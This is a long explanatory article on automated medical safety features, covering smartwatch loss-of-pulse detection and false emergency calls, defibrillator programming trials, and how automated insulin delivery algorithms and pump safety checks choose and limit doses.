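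When the countdown ends, the watch or its paired phone tries to call the emergency services. It plays the operator a recorded message saying that the watch has detected a loss of pulse and the wearer isn't responding, and giving the location. Neither the wearer nor anyone nearby can hear the message, but they can tap a button to stop it and talk to the operator. The call needs a charged device and a working mobile connection. Since the tests should take less than a minute and the check-ins take 35 seconds, the call should begin within about a minute and a half of the pulse stopping.

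Google lists two common causes of false alerts. One is taking off the watch when it wrongly registers that it is still on the wrist. The other is falling asleep on an arm and cutting off its blood supply, much as a sleeper can press on a glucose sensor. In the second case, the wrist has no pulse, the arm is still, and the sleeper may miss the vibration, so the loud sound in the countdown is the main thing that prevents a call.

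### Testing with tourniquets

Cardiac arrests are too rare to study by putting watches on a few hundred people and waiting. In *Automated loss of pulse detection on a commercial smartwatch* (*Nature*, 2025), Shah, Chen and colleagues simulated them by using an inflatable tourniquet to cut off the blood supply to the arm. To check that this was realistic, the team first put watches on patients whose doctors were briefly stopping their hearts to test implanted defibrillators. The signal at the wrist looked much the same as it did with the tourniquet.

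The team then trained the algorithm on simulated events in 99 people and more than 100,000 hours of ordinary life without a loss of pulse. In later tests with tourniquets, it detected 67.23% of simulated arrests (95% confidence interval 64.32% to 70.05%). In some tests, stunt performers wore tourniquets and acted out a collapse, according to heise online's *Google Pixel Watch 3 detects cardiac arrest and alerts rescuers*. The summary that Google's subsidiary Fitbit filed with the FDA (2025) gives a sensitivity of 69.3% in 135 people, and 64.5% after adjusting for simulated collapses.

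Google's detector misses a third of events, but without it an unwitnessed arrest brings no call at all. Google could probably catch more by loosening the tests, but this would also cause more false calls. *Just in time* (Somani and Rogers, 2024) reports that a Dutch wristband algorithm detected 98% of arrests that doctors induced in hospital, with a specificity of 99.9%. The algorithm's developers are still measuring how many false alarms it gives at home.

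Software with high specificity can also give many false alarms, depending on what the researchers count. A specificity of 99.9% means the wearer gets a false alarm about every three years if the researchers count days, but about 17 a day if they count five-second stretches of signal. The software that Demirel and colleagues built was up to 97.1% accurate on eight-second stretches, but it gave one false detection an hour.

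A tourniquet is an imperfect stand-in for a cardiac arrest. It stops the pulse in one arm of a healthy person, while someone in cardiac arrest may gasp or jerk, and the watch only checks for a lost pulse when the wearer is still. The pulse can also fade gradually in a real arrest. Van den Beuken, Tuinman and colleagues (2026), in *First automated detection of a cardiac arrest using a commercially available smartwatch*, put a Samsung watch on an 82-year-old man after doctors had withdrawn life support. Their own algorithm later identified the arrest from the recording, but his pulse had faded over about three minutes, and Google's algorithm is designed to detect a sudden drop. The sensitivity of Google's algorithm in real arrests could therefore be well below 67%.

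### What a million wearers would mean

Across two studies of everyday use, Shah and colleagues counted one unintentional emergency call per 21.67 user-years. At that rate, a million people wearing the watch for a year would trigger about 46,000 such calls.

Athletech News reports more than 356,000 cardiac arrests a year outside hospital in the United States, over half of them unwitnessed. (It describes them all as deaths, but Somani and Rogers put survival at 9.1%.) In a population of about 340 million, that is roughly 1,050 arrests per million people a year, of which about 520 are unwitnessed. If the watch detected 67% of those, about 350 of some 46,000 calls would be real, or one in 130.

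The estimate of 46,000 false calls for a million wearers is very uncertain because it rests on a single false call. With one event, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.025 to 5.6 events, so the true number could be from about 1,200 to 260,000. The study also counted time with the watch on the wrist, and most people take theirs off to charge it.

Two other figures for how often the same feature makes calls differ widely. Google's instructions report one false call in 7.75 user-years in one of its clinical studies. Fitbit's summary for the FDA gives what appears to be the same result as a "day-level specificity" of 99.965%, which sounds much better. The summary also reports one call per 75 person-years in real-world use. That figure includes any real emergencies, and Fitbit doesn't say how many there were.

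| Evidence | Rate of calls | Calls a year from a million wearers | Share that would be real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One clinical study, 131 people | 1 false call in 7.75 years | 129,000 | 0.3% |
| Two studies in *Nature* | 1 false call in 21.67 years | 46,000 | 0.75% |
| Real-world use | 1 call of any kind in 75 years | 13,000 | 2.6% |

With the looser threshold of 0.6%, the feature fails on the worst of these rates, barely passes on the *Nature* rate and passes easily on the real-world rate. With the stricter threshold of 2.4%, it passes only on the real-world rate, and barely. That rate is probably the most relevant because it is based on the most use, but it comes from the company selling the watch.

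The share of calls made for real cardiac arrests could be even lower, because Google tells people at high risk of sudden cardiac death not to rely on the feature, and smartwatch buyers are probably younger and healthier than average. But the figure of 350 leaves out witnessed arrests, where an automatic call might still save a minute while a bystander panics.

Without check-ins, there would be far more false calls. In one study the watch showed 16 check-ins, and wearers cleared 15. In real-world use, wearers cleared more than 98%. At one call per 75 person-years, that implies at least 50 check-ins for each call, so the average wearer gets at least one check-in every year and a half. This is a small burden compared with the alarms many people with diabetes put up with.

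Not every false call would send out an ambulance, because in many countries an operator answers first, and a wearer who wakes up can explain that there is no emergency. Google tells people not to hang up after an accidental call, since an operator who hears nothing may have to assume the emergency is real.

### Falls, crashes and breathing

Phones and watches already called for help after falls and car crashes before Google added pulse detection. Heise online reports that Apple's crash detection made false calls from ski resorts and rollercoasters, where sudden stops can resemble a collision. The Björn Steiger Foundation, a German emergency-care charity, warns that false calls from fall detection tie up rescuers who may be needed elsewhere. Neither source gives a count, so it is hard to say how serious the problem is. But the ski resort calls show that false calls can cluster, so a rate that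 seems tolerable nationally could overwhelm a dispatch centre near a busy slope.

In *Wearable saving lives*, Jansen, Jaspers Focks and colleagues describe a person whose heart stopped while nobody was watching. The fall detection on their smartwatch alerted emergency contacts and an ambulance, and the person made a complete neurological recovery. The case is good evidence that such an alert can work, but it can't show how often, because doctors are less likely to write up an unnecessary ambulance trip than a rescue.

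Google has since added Breathing Emergency Detection, which looks for severe drops in blood oxygen from causes such as choking or a drug overdose. The watch similarly vibrates, sounds a loud warning and counts down before making an automatic call, according to T3's *Your Pixel Watch 4 just got a cool new feature* (2026). It stops working once the wearer has been asleep for more than 30 minutes, partly because sleep apnoea also lowers blood oxygen. This should prevent many false calls, but the watch could miss an overdose in someone who fell asleep after taking the drug.

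### Shocking without asking

An implanted defibrillator acts without checking in with the patient. It measures the heart's electrical activity directly through a wire, and the heart must beat faster than a set rate for a set time to trigger treatment. The device may first try pacing, a short burst of rapid electrical pulses that can interrupt an abnormal rhythm without a painful shock.

*Out-of-hospital cardiac arrest detection by a wearable* (Edgar, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) describes a 64-year-old man whose heart went into a dangerous rhythm while he was cycling alone. His defibrillator responded with one burst of pacing, which made the rhythm worse. He fell off his bike unconscious. The device charged for nine seconds, then gave a shock that restored his heartbeat, and he made his own way home.

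The man was also wearing a research wristband. When a data scientist who didn't know about the arrest ran the recording through the Dutch algorithm, it detected the loss of pulse and showed an alert lasting 40 seconds. Google's check-ins alone take 35 seconds, and the defibrillator would have treated him before a watch completed them.

The drawback is that the device may mistakenly shock someone who is wide awake. The usual cause is a fast but less dangerous rhythm from the upper chambers of the heart, which pushes the heart rate over the threshold. The device can also count electrical noise as heartbeats.

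Moss, Schuger and colleagues (2012) tested more cautious triggers in the MADIT-RIT trial, reported in *Reduction in Inappropriate Therapy and Mortality through ICD Programming*. "Inappropriate therapy" here means pacing or a shock for anything other than a dangerous rhythm from the lower chambers. The 1,500 participants were at risk of such a rhythm but had not yet had one. The researchers randomly assigned each person's defibrillator to one of three settings and followed the participants for 1.4 years on average.

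| Setting | Heart rate (beats per minute) and delay before treatment | Had inappropriate therapy | Died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 170–199 for 2.5 seconds, or 200 and over for 1 second | 20% | 6.6% |
| High-rate | 200 and over for 2.5 seconds | 4% | 3.2% |
| Delayed | 170–199 for 60 seconds, 200–249 for 12 seconds, or 250 and over for 2.5 seconds | 5% | 4.3% |

Both cautious settings cut inappropriate therapy by about three quarters or more. The high-rate group also had roughly half as many deaths as the conventional group. The delayed group had fewer deaths too, but that difference could be due to chance. The whole trial had only 71 deaths, and it was funded by Boston Scientific, which makes defibrillators. It is also unclear why fewer people died. Most of the inappropriate therapy was pacing, not shocks, and the cyclist's case shows that pacing can turn one dangerous rhythm into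 a worse one.

The share of patients who received appropriate therapy also fell, from 22% in the conventional group to 9% in the high-rate group and 6% in the delayed group. Since deaths did not rise, many of the rhythms that the conventional setting treated would probably have stopped on their own within a few more seconds.

Doctors have largely applied these lessons. In an international consensus statement, Wilkoff, Fauchier and colleagues (2015) recommended higher rate thresholds and longer delays for people like those in the trial. Inappropriate shocks still happen. In *Subcutaneous or Transvenous Defibrillator Therapy*, Knops, Olde Nordkamp and colleagues (2020) found that over four years, 7.3% of patients with a wire inside the heart had at least one inappropriate shock, as did 9.7% of those with a wire under the skin.

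That is about one patient in 40 to 55 each year, which is close to the rate at which Google's watch makes false calls. Yet a defibrillator's action is far more likely to be justified. In the high-rate group of MADIT-RIT, about twice as many people had appropriate therapy as inappropriate therapy, whereas the best estimate is that perhaps 3% of the watch's calls are real. Much of the difference arises because doctors implant defibrillators in people with a high risk of cardiac arrest, while Google's feature is for people without a high risk. Edgar and colleagues suggest offering a wristband to high-risk people who have no defibrillator, which would produce many more real alarms for the same number of false ones.

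## How automated insulin delivery turns readings into doses

*On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* describes an early roadmap that began with pumps that stop insulin at a low reading and ended with pumps that need almost nothing from the user. A wrong reading can do more harm at each successive stage.

The Veo stops insulin when a glucose reading is low, and Basal-IQ stops it when a low is predicted. Neither can deliver more insulin than the user programmed. A controller that adjusts basal insulin can exceed the programmed amount, but only gradually. One that gives correction boluses (extra doses for high glucose) can deliver an hour's worth of insulin or more at once.

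Doses for unannounced meals carry the most risk because meals need the most insulin. For example, a person might need one unit for every 10 grams of carbohydrate, and each unit might lower their glucose by 50 mg/dL. They would need five units for a dinner with 50 grams of carbohydrate. If a sensor fault triggered that dose when they hadn't eaten, it would be enough to lower their glucose by 250 mg/dL.

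A July 2026 guide from ADCES, the professional association of US diabetes educators, describes what five systems on the American market do automatically.

| System | Forecast | Changes basal insulin | Gives correction boluses | Target (mg/dL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| twiist | 6 hours | Up to a maximum rate in the settings | No | Middle of a chosen range within 87–180 |
| Omnipod 5 | 60 minutes | Up to four times the usual rate | No | 100 to 150 |
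| Tandem t:slim X2 and Mobi | 30 minutes | Yes | At most once an hour, if the forecast is above 180 | 112.5–160 |
| MiniMed 780G | Recent trend | Yes | Up to every 5 minutes, if glucose is above 120 | 100, 110 or 120 |
| iLet | Recent trend | Yes | Up to every 5 minutes, if glucose is above target | 110, 120 or 130 |

All five systems recalculate basal insulin every five minutes, and all expect the user to announce meals. The iLet requires the least input. Its user enters a body weight at the start and, at each meal, reports only whether it is usual, larger or smaller. According to the FDA, the software determines every basal, correction and meal dose by itself.

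### Three ways to choose a dose

The MiniMed 780G uses a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, a design that engineers also use for ovens and cruise control. It starts from the error, which is glucose minus the target, and adds three terms:

insulin rate = (P × error) + (I × running total of errors) + (D × rate of change)

The numbers P, I and D set the strength of the proportional, integral and derivative terms. The proportional term responds to how high glucose is now. The integral term grows while glucose is above the target and shrinks while glucose is below it, so over several hours the term settles near the person's background insulin need. The derivative term adds to the dose when glucose is rising and subtracts from it when glucose is falling.

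In an invented example, glucose is 160 mg/dL and the target is 110, so the error is 50. If P is 0.02 units an hour per mg/dL, the proportional term is 1 unit an hour. The integral term has settled at 0.9 units an hour. If D is 0.6 and glucose is rising by 1 mg/dL a minute, the total is 2.5 units an hour. If glucose is falling by 3 mg/dL a minute, the total is only 0.1, even though glucose is still well above the target.

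Model-predictive control (MPC) chooses insulin doses by forecasting their effect on glucose. According to *Automated insulin delivery in older adults with type 1 diabetes* (Galeano, Catena Mobilia and colleagues, 2026), it is the most common approach in current products, including Omnipod 5, Tandem's Control-IQ and the phone app CamAPS FX. The software contains equations for how insulin and food change glucose. It estimates the person's present state from recent readings and doses, forecasts the effect of various possible doses, and scores each forecast. It then picks the best-scoring dose within the safety limits. The pump delivers only the part of that dose due before the next calculation, when the process repeats.

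Suppose the model forecasts a glucose of 150 mg/dL without extra insulin, the target is 110, and each unit lowers glucose by 50. For an extra dose of *u* units, a very simple score, where lower is better, would be:

score = (150 − 50u − 110)² + 1500u²

The squared bracket measures the distance from the target, and 1500u² is a penalty for extra insulin. Giving no insulin scores 1,600, giving the 0.8 units that would reach the target exactly scores 960, and giving 0.5 units scores 600, the lowest possible score. The pump would therefore give 0.5 units, which would bring glucose to 125 mg/dL instead of 110. Raising the 1,500 would make the system more cautious.

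OpenAPS is a free system that people build themselves. Dana Lewis and Scott Leibrand, neither of them a control engineer, started it in 2014–15. A careful patient could do its core calculation on paper. The software calculates how much the insulin already in the body should lower glucose. It then compares the recent change in glucose with the change expected from that insulin, and assumes that any difference will continue for about half an hour.

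Suppose glucose is 180 mg/dL and 0.6 units of insulin are still acting, which should lower it by 30, to 150. That insulin should be lowering glucose by 2 mg/dL every five minutes, but glucose is rising by 1, perhaps because of a snack. Over half an hour, this difference of 3 mg/dL every five minutes adds 18, bringing the forecast to 168. If the target is 110 and each unit lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL, the person needs (168 − 110) ÷ 50, or 1.16 more units. OpenAPS raises the basal rate by 2.32 units an hour for 30 minutes, which would deliver the 1.16 units, and recalculates five minutes later. A newer version can give part of the dose as tiny boluses.

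In practice, these designs are more alike than their names suggest. *Why AID Algorithms Don’t Improve* (Heller, 2026) summarizes Control-IQ as a handful of thresholds. The system stops insulin when predicted glucose is below 70 mg/dL, reduces basal insulin between 70 and 112.5, keeps the programmed rate between 112.5 and 160, and increases it above 160. If predicted glucose is above 180, it also gives 60% of a full correction bolus.

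There is little evidence that one type of controller works better than another. In *The CRUMB study*, 20 young people aged 11 to 18 who used either the 780G or a Tandem pump ate test breakfasts. When they didn't announce the meal, glucose peaked lower with the 780G's PID controller than with Tandem's MPC. But the participants seem to have kept their own pumps, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, and the breakfasts contained only 30 grams of carbohydrate. The difference could also come from how often each product is allowed to give a bolus.

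### Insulin on board

Glucose responds to insulin so slowly that a controller needs a record of what it has already given. For a person with a target of 110 mg/dL whose glucose falls 50 mg/dL per unit of insulin, the correction for a reading of 220 is (220 − 110) ÷ 50, or 2.2 units. Five minutes later, little of that insulin has reached the blood and the reading is still about 220. A controller that used only the reading would give another 2.2 units. By the end of an hour it would have given twelve doses, or 26.4 units, for a single episode of high glucose, an amount that could easily be fatal.

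The remedy is to subtract the insulin on board:

dose = (glucose − target) ÷ sensitivity − insulin on board

Sensitivity here means the fall in glucose per unit of insulin. At the second reading the person still needs 2.2 units, but almost all of the 2.2 units already given has yet to act, so the new dose is close to zero. If glucose is 190 an hour later and 1.7 units remain, the formula gives 1.6 − 1.7, which is negative, so the pump gives no new dose. MPC includes this remaining insulin in its forecast. The basic PID formula doesn't account for past doses, so designers usually add a term that reduces the output while earlier insulin is still acting.

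The software estimates insulin on board from past doses and an assumed active insulin time, because no sensor measures it. Users can change the active insulin time on the 780G, and ADCES notes that two hours gives the most aggressive dosing. Suppose, for simplicity, that insulin wears off at a constant rate. One hour after a dose of 2.2 units, the software would estimate 1.65 units on board with a four-hour setting and 1.1 with a two-hour setting. If four hours is right, the two-hour estimate is 0.55 units too low, and that uncounted insulin is enough to lower glucose by another 27 mg/dL.

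### When the reading is wrong

Subtracting insulin on board prevents repeated doses for one reading, but it doesn't help if the reading is false. Suppose the same person has no insulin on board, and the sensor shows 220 mg/dL when their glucose is really 150. They need (150 − 110) ÷ 50, or 0.8 units, but the formula gives 2.2. That is enough to lower their glucose from 150 to 40, which can cause a seizure.

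The general result is simple. Let *S* be the sensor reading, *G* the true glucose, *T* the target and *F* the fall per unit. The dose is (S − T) ÷ F, and the true glucose afterwards is:

G − F × (S − T) ÷ F = T − (S − G)

Glucose ends up below the target by exactly the sensor's error. *F* cancels out, so someone who needs very little insulin and someone who needs a lot would end up equally low. (The calculation assumes that they eat nothing and that the pump makes no later adjustment.)

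Several features of real systems reduce the effect of a false reading. If the pump gives only 60% of the correction, as Control-IQ does, the dose is 1.32 units and glucose falls to 84 mg/dL instead of 40. A system without automatic boluses can add insulin only through the basal rate. If the usual rate is 1 unit an hour and the cap is four times that, Omnipod 5 can deliver at most an extra 0.25 units before the next reading. That lowers glucose by about 12 mg/dL, so one false reading does little damage.

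If accurate readings resume right after the 2.2-unit dose, the pump can also offset the 1.4-unit surplus by pausing basal insulin. But at a basal rate of 1 unit an hour, this takes 84 minutes, and glucose may already be low by then.

A sensor that is wrong by the same amount all day causes a different problem. Suppose its reading is always S = G + b, where *b* is a constant bias. A controller with an integral term keeps changing the insulin for as long as the average reading differs from the target. It can settle only when:

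S = T, so G + b = T, and therefore G = T − b

With a target of 110 mg/dL, the loop would hold true glucose at 70 if the sensor read 40 too high, or at 150 if it read 40 too low, and the sensor would record 110 in both cases.

The protections that work well against a single false reading do much less when the sensor consistently reads too high. A controller that gives 60% of each correction will still approach the same wrong level, in more steps. The automatic stop relies on the same biased readings, so if it triggers at a reading of 70, true glucose will be 30 by then. A limit on total insulin is also unlikely to help, because in this simple model, moving glucose from 110 to 70 takes 0.8 units once, after which the person's insulin use looks normal.

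When a sensor reads too high, a higher glucose target helps because it leaves more room for error. A target range also helps. Control-IQ keeps the programmed basal rate when it forecasts glucose between 112.5 and 160 mg/dL. If the sensor read 40 mg/dL too high, the system would therefore tolerate true values between 72.5 and 120 mg/dL, and it would not push everyone to the bottom of that range. Only independent information, such as a finger-prick test or a second sensor, can correct the error itself.

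Most biases are much smaller than 40 mg/dL. A sensor that reads 10% too high would lead a loop with a target of 110 to hold glucose at 100, which is harmless, but the same bias could easily affect a comparison between products. Close Concerns' *ATTD 2026 Day #2 Highlights* (2026), a report from a diabetes technology conference, describes 4,364 people who kept their MiniMed 780G and switched to a different sensor. Their time in range rose from 75% to 77%. The presenter credited this to more hours in automated mode, but a small difference in bias between the two sensors could also produce a rise that size.

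### What the trials found

The fairest test of an algorithm gives the comparison group a pump and a sensor too, but has them decide their own doses. iDCL, the largest of the trials below, made this comparison for six months with 168 people aged 14 to 71. Galeano and colleagues summarise it along with three trials in older adults, in which each participant tried both treatments.

| Trial and algorithm | Participants | Time in range, automated against manual | Time below 70 mg/dL |
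|---|---|---|---|
| iDCL, Control-IQ | 168, aged 14–71 | 11 points higher | Reduced |
| AIDE-T1D, Control-IQ | 82, aged 65–86 | 8.9 points higher | 1.58% against 2.57% |
| Multinational trial, CamAPS FX | 37, aged 60 and over | 79.9% against 71.4% | Reduced |
| ORACL, closed loop | 30, aged 60 and over | 75.2% against 69.0% | 0.5 points lower |

Eleven points is more than two and a half extra hours in range every day. Time below range also fell, so the gain didn't come simply from giving everyone more insulin. In another trial, of 72 adults at high risk of lows, automated delivery cut time below 70 mg/dL by 3.7 points, or about 53 minutes a day.

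A meta-analysis of 12 randomised trials found that time in range was 10.66 percentage points higher and HbA1c 0.34 percentage points lower with automated insulin delivery than with non-automated delivery. A trial of the iLet found an 11-point gain in time in range and a 0.5-point fall in HbA1c.

Severe lows and ketoacidosis are much harder to study because they are rare. UVA Health's *FDA Approves UVA-Developed Artificial Pancreas* reports that nobody in either iDCL group had a severe low. The only case of ketoacidosis was in the automated group, after a problem with the equipment that carries insulin from the pump. The 12-trial analysis found no significant increase in either complication, which is reassuring but doesn't show a reduction. Jia and Liu (2026) conclude in *Continuous glucose monitoring, automated insulin delivery, and remote care in adolescents* that automated delivery lowers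 the risk of both, but they include real-world studies, where people who get a newer pump may also have better care.

The evidence that automated delivery reduces severe lows is stronger in older people. A meta-analysis of five randomised trials with 482 participants found 84% lower odds of a severe low. In the CamAPS FX trial, every severe low happened while people were using the manual system. But the trials included few people who were frail or had several illnesses, and a fault they can't deal with may harm them most.

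People with type 2 diabetes gain more time in range, probably because they start with less. *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes* (Ali, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) combined ten randomised trials with 786 participants and found a gain of 22 percentage points, or more than five hours a day. In October 2026 the FDA cleared the twiist system for adults with type 2 diabetes who use insulin. In its 13-week trial of 307 adults, time in range rose from 57% to 73% and nobody had a severe low, according to Bellini (2026) in *Diabetes Dialogue*.

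Even temporary automation may be useful in type 2 diabetes. Close Concerns describes a trial in which an automated system adjusted only the basal insulin of 16 adults with type 2 diabetes. Their time in range rose by about 20 points while they used the system, and stayed stable after they returned to injections at the dose the algorithm had found. A comparison group whose doses followed CGM readings did about as well in the end. The main benefit may therefore be speed, since the usual process of raising the dose between clinic visits can take about 16 weeks.

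### Loops that need no meal announcements

Food can raise glucose well before insulin from a pump lowers it. If a person announces dinner 15 minutes early, the pump can start delivering insulin before the meal. Without an announcement, a fully closed loop has to wait for the sensor to register a rise, then estimate whether a meal caused it and how large the meal is. Dosing at the first small rise risks responding to a sensor error, but by the time a meal is certain, glucose will already be high.

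MiniMed, once part of Medtronic, is developing an algorithm called Vivera that doses for unannounced meals. According to Close Concerns, it estimates how much carbohydrate the person has eaten without insulin to cover it, forecasts glucose over the next four hours, and gives the largest bolus that keeps the forecast above the target. Users can still announce meals. The active insulin time no longer affects the automatic doses, so setting it wrong can't make them too aggressive. But Vivera also offers a target of 90 mg/dL, at which a sensor that reads 20 mg/dL too high could hold true glucose at 70.

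In Vivera's first trial, which Bellini summarises, 24 adults spent three weeks announcing every meal, three weeks announcing none and three weeks announcing meals as they chose. Their time in range was 82.3%, 73.8% and 76.7% respectively, so they spent about two hours less in range each day when they announced no meals than when they announced them all. Time below 54 mg/dL never exceeded 0.3%, with no obvious increase in dangerous lows when announcements stopped, and there were no serious adverse events related to the device.

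These adults already had unusually good glucose control, with an average HbA1c of 6.9%. Close Concerns also reports results from 13 young people aged 8 to 17, whose average HbA1c was 7.6%. They spent 74% of the time in range when they announced every meal and 65% when they announced none. In both trials everyone went through the phases in the same order, and the adults' results improved during the three weeks without announcements. The algorithm may have been adapting to them, in which case a longer trial would have shown a smaller drop in time in range.

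The University of Virginia's AIDANET also works with or without meal announcements. It combines a small neural network that helps determine each dose, a module that checks glucose readings for signs of a meal, and another that adjusts dosing to the user's recent results. It keeps the safety protections of older algorithms.

The neural network reproduces the doses of an earlier version about 300 times its size, according to *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026). When researchers compared the two, 99% of the smaller network's doses were within 0.032 units of the original's, and the doses were identical when glucose was below 70 mg/dL. A network that copies a known controller this closely is much easier to check than one that learns its own way of dosing.

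In AIDANET's pilot study, six adults spent 67.7% of the time in range and 1.6% below 70 mg/dL without announcing meals. A larger trial, FCL@Home, compared one week on AIDANET with one week on each person's usual hybrid system. Its 34 participants, adults and adolescents, first spent five supervised days in a hotel. Average glucose with AIDANET was no worse than with usual care, within a preset margin of 10 mg/dL. People who started with an HbA1c of 8% or more improved most, and AIDANET did better than usual care overnight. This is a good result for a system that works without meal announcements, but one week is too short to learn much about rare failures.

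Two other small trials had similar results. *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* describes a study of 35 adults in which fully automated control kept glucose in range more than 70% of the time. A version designed to anticipate meals did not control glucose any better after meals. *Fully closed-loop systems* reports on 16 adolescents at a residential camp who used a locked version of AAPS, an Android system related to OpenAPS. Their average time in range was between 79.9% and 83.3% whether they entered carbohydrates, gave a rough description of the meal or announced nothing. They used each method for only three days, and camp staff were nearby, so their results at home would probably be worse.

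Regulators have cleared one system that doesn't require users to announce meals. Diabeloop, a French company, received European approval for its DBLG2 algorithm in August 2025 and FDA clearance in December for people aged 12 and over with type 1 diabetes. The company says that announcing meals may still improve results. It reports that among 2,335 adults who used its previous algorithm, those who announced less than one meal a day spent 67% of the time with their glucose in range, compared with 72.5% for those who announced three or more. Users chose how often to announce meals, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap.

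Vivera and AIDANET are still experimental. In a November press release, MiniMed (2026) described its next fully closed loop as "investigational". Isaacs (2026) reports in *Diabetes Dialogue* that neural-network systems have reached phase 3 trials.

Isaacs also describes a new framework for what should count as a fully closed loop. The system must work without requiring users to announce meals or activity, keep time below 54 mg/dL under 1%, and improve quality of life for people who start with a poor one. The lowest of its three classes requires more than 50% of the time between 70 and 140 mg/dL, roughly equivalent to 70% in the usual range. By that rough conversion, the adults in the Vivera trial, but not the adolescents, met the lowest class's glucose standard without announcements. The highest class requires more than 90% in the narrower range, far beyond any result here.

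Exercise may be harder for automated systems to handle than food. Rayhan Lal, a Stanford endocrinologist with type 1 diabetes, told the conference that motion sensors don't fully capture how intense exercise is, and that aerobic and anaerobic exercise affect glucose differently. A pump can respond to an unannounced meal by delivering more insulin, but if someone goes running an hour after a large bolus, the pump can only stop delivering more.

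### Have the algorithms stopped improving?

Heller argues that ten years of work on insulin delivery algorithms has achieved almost nothing. Users of the first hybrid loop had an average HbA1c of about 7%, and users of today's hybrid systems have about the same. Without human input, he says, time in range is only about 50%. People who inject insulin with a smart pen at least three times a day have a time in range of 70.3%, about the same as people with automated pumps.

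He argues that glucose is the wrong kind of thing to control because hormones, food, sleep and exercise all affect each other, and the body changes over time. He compares this system to a double pendulum, in which one pendulum hangs from another and tiny differences at the start soon lead to completely different movements. If engineers can't predict such a system, he argues, they can't control it, and a better algorithm won't help.

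The randomised trials contradict the broadest version of this claim. Heller mostly compares different groups of people, and those who reliably inject three times a day are likely to do well with any treatment. When researchers assigned similar people to automated or manual dosing, those on automated dosing spent about two and a half more hours a day in range. Heller's own figures also show a gain, from about 64% of time in range with Basal-IQ, which only stops insulin, to about 74% with Control-IQ, which also adds it.

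He has a better case on recent progress. In the Vivera trial, adults who announced every meal spent 82.3% of the time in range, no better than the roughly 83% they had spent on the 780G. Galeano and colleagues found no head-to-head randomised trials of commercial systems, so any ranking of them relies on indirect comparisons. The 12-trial analysis also found that HbA1c fell by only 0.34 points, while the conversion Heller uses predicts a fall of about 0.5 points from a 10.66-point gain in time in range. Hybrid systems may well have reached a plateau for people who already use them carefully.

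Chaos is a poor explanation for that plateau, though. Engineers can balance a double pendulum upright with a motor at its base, even though nobody can predict its free movement for long. The controller measures the position many times a second and corrects small errors before they grow. Similarly, an insulin loop only needs a forecast good enough for the next hour or so, and it replaces that forecast every five minutes. OpenAPS, which Heller cites as proof that the mathematics was unnecessary, uses the same kind of feedback. If simple rules can control glucose about as well as a commercial algorithm, glucose can't be as hard to control as he suggests.

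The delay in insulin's action is a more likely cause. A motor moves a pendulum immediately, but insulin under the skin takes much longer to act. If this delay is the main obstacle, automated systems should do best at night, when nobody is eating, and get worse when people stop announcing meals. Trial results fit both predictions. The benefit in the ORACL trial was mostly overnight, AIDANET beat usual care overnight but not clearly by day, and Vivera's adults lost 8.5 points when they stopped announcing meals. These results are hard to reconcile with Heller's claim that even the night is too complex for an algorithm to manage.

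His figure of 50% without human input also looks out of date, since the Vivera and AIDANET studies found between 65% and 74%. Both studies were small and short, and many of the volunteers were already doing well, so ordinary users may not match these results. But the studies are the most direct evidence on the question, and the 65% came from adolescents whose average HbA1c was well above the adults'.

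Heller also measures progress only by glucose, and thinks a system that lets people skip announcements invites them to stop paying attention. The young people in the Vivera study announced nearly five meals a day on the 780G and spent 68% of the time in range. When they could choose, they gave themselves about one bolus a day and spent the same share of time in range. Many families would call that a large improvement, but the Vivera researchers have not yet measured how burdensome each approach was for users.

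## Safety checks, and the faults they miss or cause

The dose a controller chooses usually has to pass a separate set of checks, called the safety layer, before the pump delivers it. The safety layer can reduce, delay or reject a dose but doesn't choose one. A good safety layer lets designers use an ambitious control design without relying on it completely.

### What a dose has to pass

The simplest safety check on an automated insulin pump is a cap on each dose. This catches gross errors, such as a misplaced decimal point that turns 2.5 units into 25. But with a cap of 3 units, a controller that runs every five minutes could still give 36 units in an hour. A second limit, on insulin on board (the insulin still acting from earlier doses), prevents that. If the limit is 5 units and 4 are still acting, the pump can give only one more.

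A good limit is hard to choose because one that allows a 5-unit dinner dose also allows 5 units when the user hasn't eaten. A hybrid system can keep a tighter limit on its automatic doses because the user announces the large ones, but a fully closed loop can't.

Small errors can also stay under both limits. Suppose a faulty controller adds 0.05 units to every five-minute dose. Over four hours, this adds 2.4 units, enough to lower glucose by 120 mg/dL. If each dose wears off at a constant rate over four hours, only about 1.2 of the extra units are still active at the end, far below a limit of 5 units. The safety layer would permit every dose, although together they are an overdose.

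Other checks use the glucose readings. A lockout blocks new insulin while glucose is falling fast, say by more than 2 mg/dL a minute. The slow overdose would lower glucose by at most 0.5 mg/dL a minute, so it wouldn't trigger the lockout. The pump also stops insulin when glucose is low, which would eventually interrupt the overdose if the sensor was accurate.

A plausibility test rejects readings that a body is very unlikely to produce. A drop from 150 to 60 mg/dL in five minutes, or 18 a minute, almost certainly comes from the sensor. But these tests don't detect a steady bias. If the sensor always reads *b* too high, the change between two readings is:

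(G₂ + b) − (G₁ + b) = G₂ − G₁

A safety layer that uses the same sensor as the controller is subject to the same sensor error, however well engineers write the software. If the sensor reads too high or too low by a constant amount, a check on the change between readings will miss the error, because the bias cancels out and the trend looks normal. Some of the FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors that Abbott recalled might have passed such checks for days.

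The pump also has to check that insulin can get out. A kink in the tubing can block it, and pumps usually detect this from the extra pressure or motor force, which takes time to build up. For example, if an alarm sounds only after 2 units of insulin are trapped, a basal rate of 0.5 units an hour would take four hours to trigger it. A more sensitive alarm would sound sooner but would also give more false alarms.

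### When the readings stop

Sensors lose their connection, fail and run out. The pump then needs a fallback mode, because a complete stop could lead to ketoacidosis.

Fallback rates differ among current systems. A Tandem pump with its Control-IQ+ software off delivers the user's programmed basal profile, according to the FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025). When the Omnipod 5 has no recent readings, it delivers the lower of the programmed rate and a baseline calculated from recent insulin use. The MiniMed 780G delivers a fixed rate, based on its delivery history, for up to four hours and then returns to manual mode.

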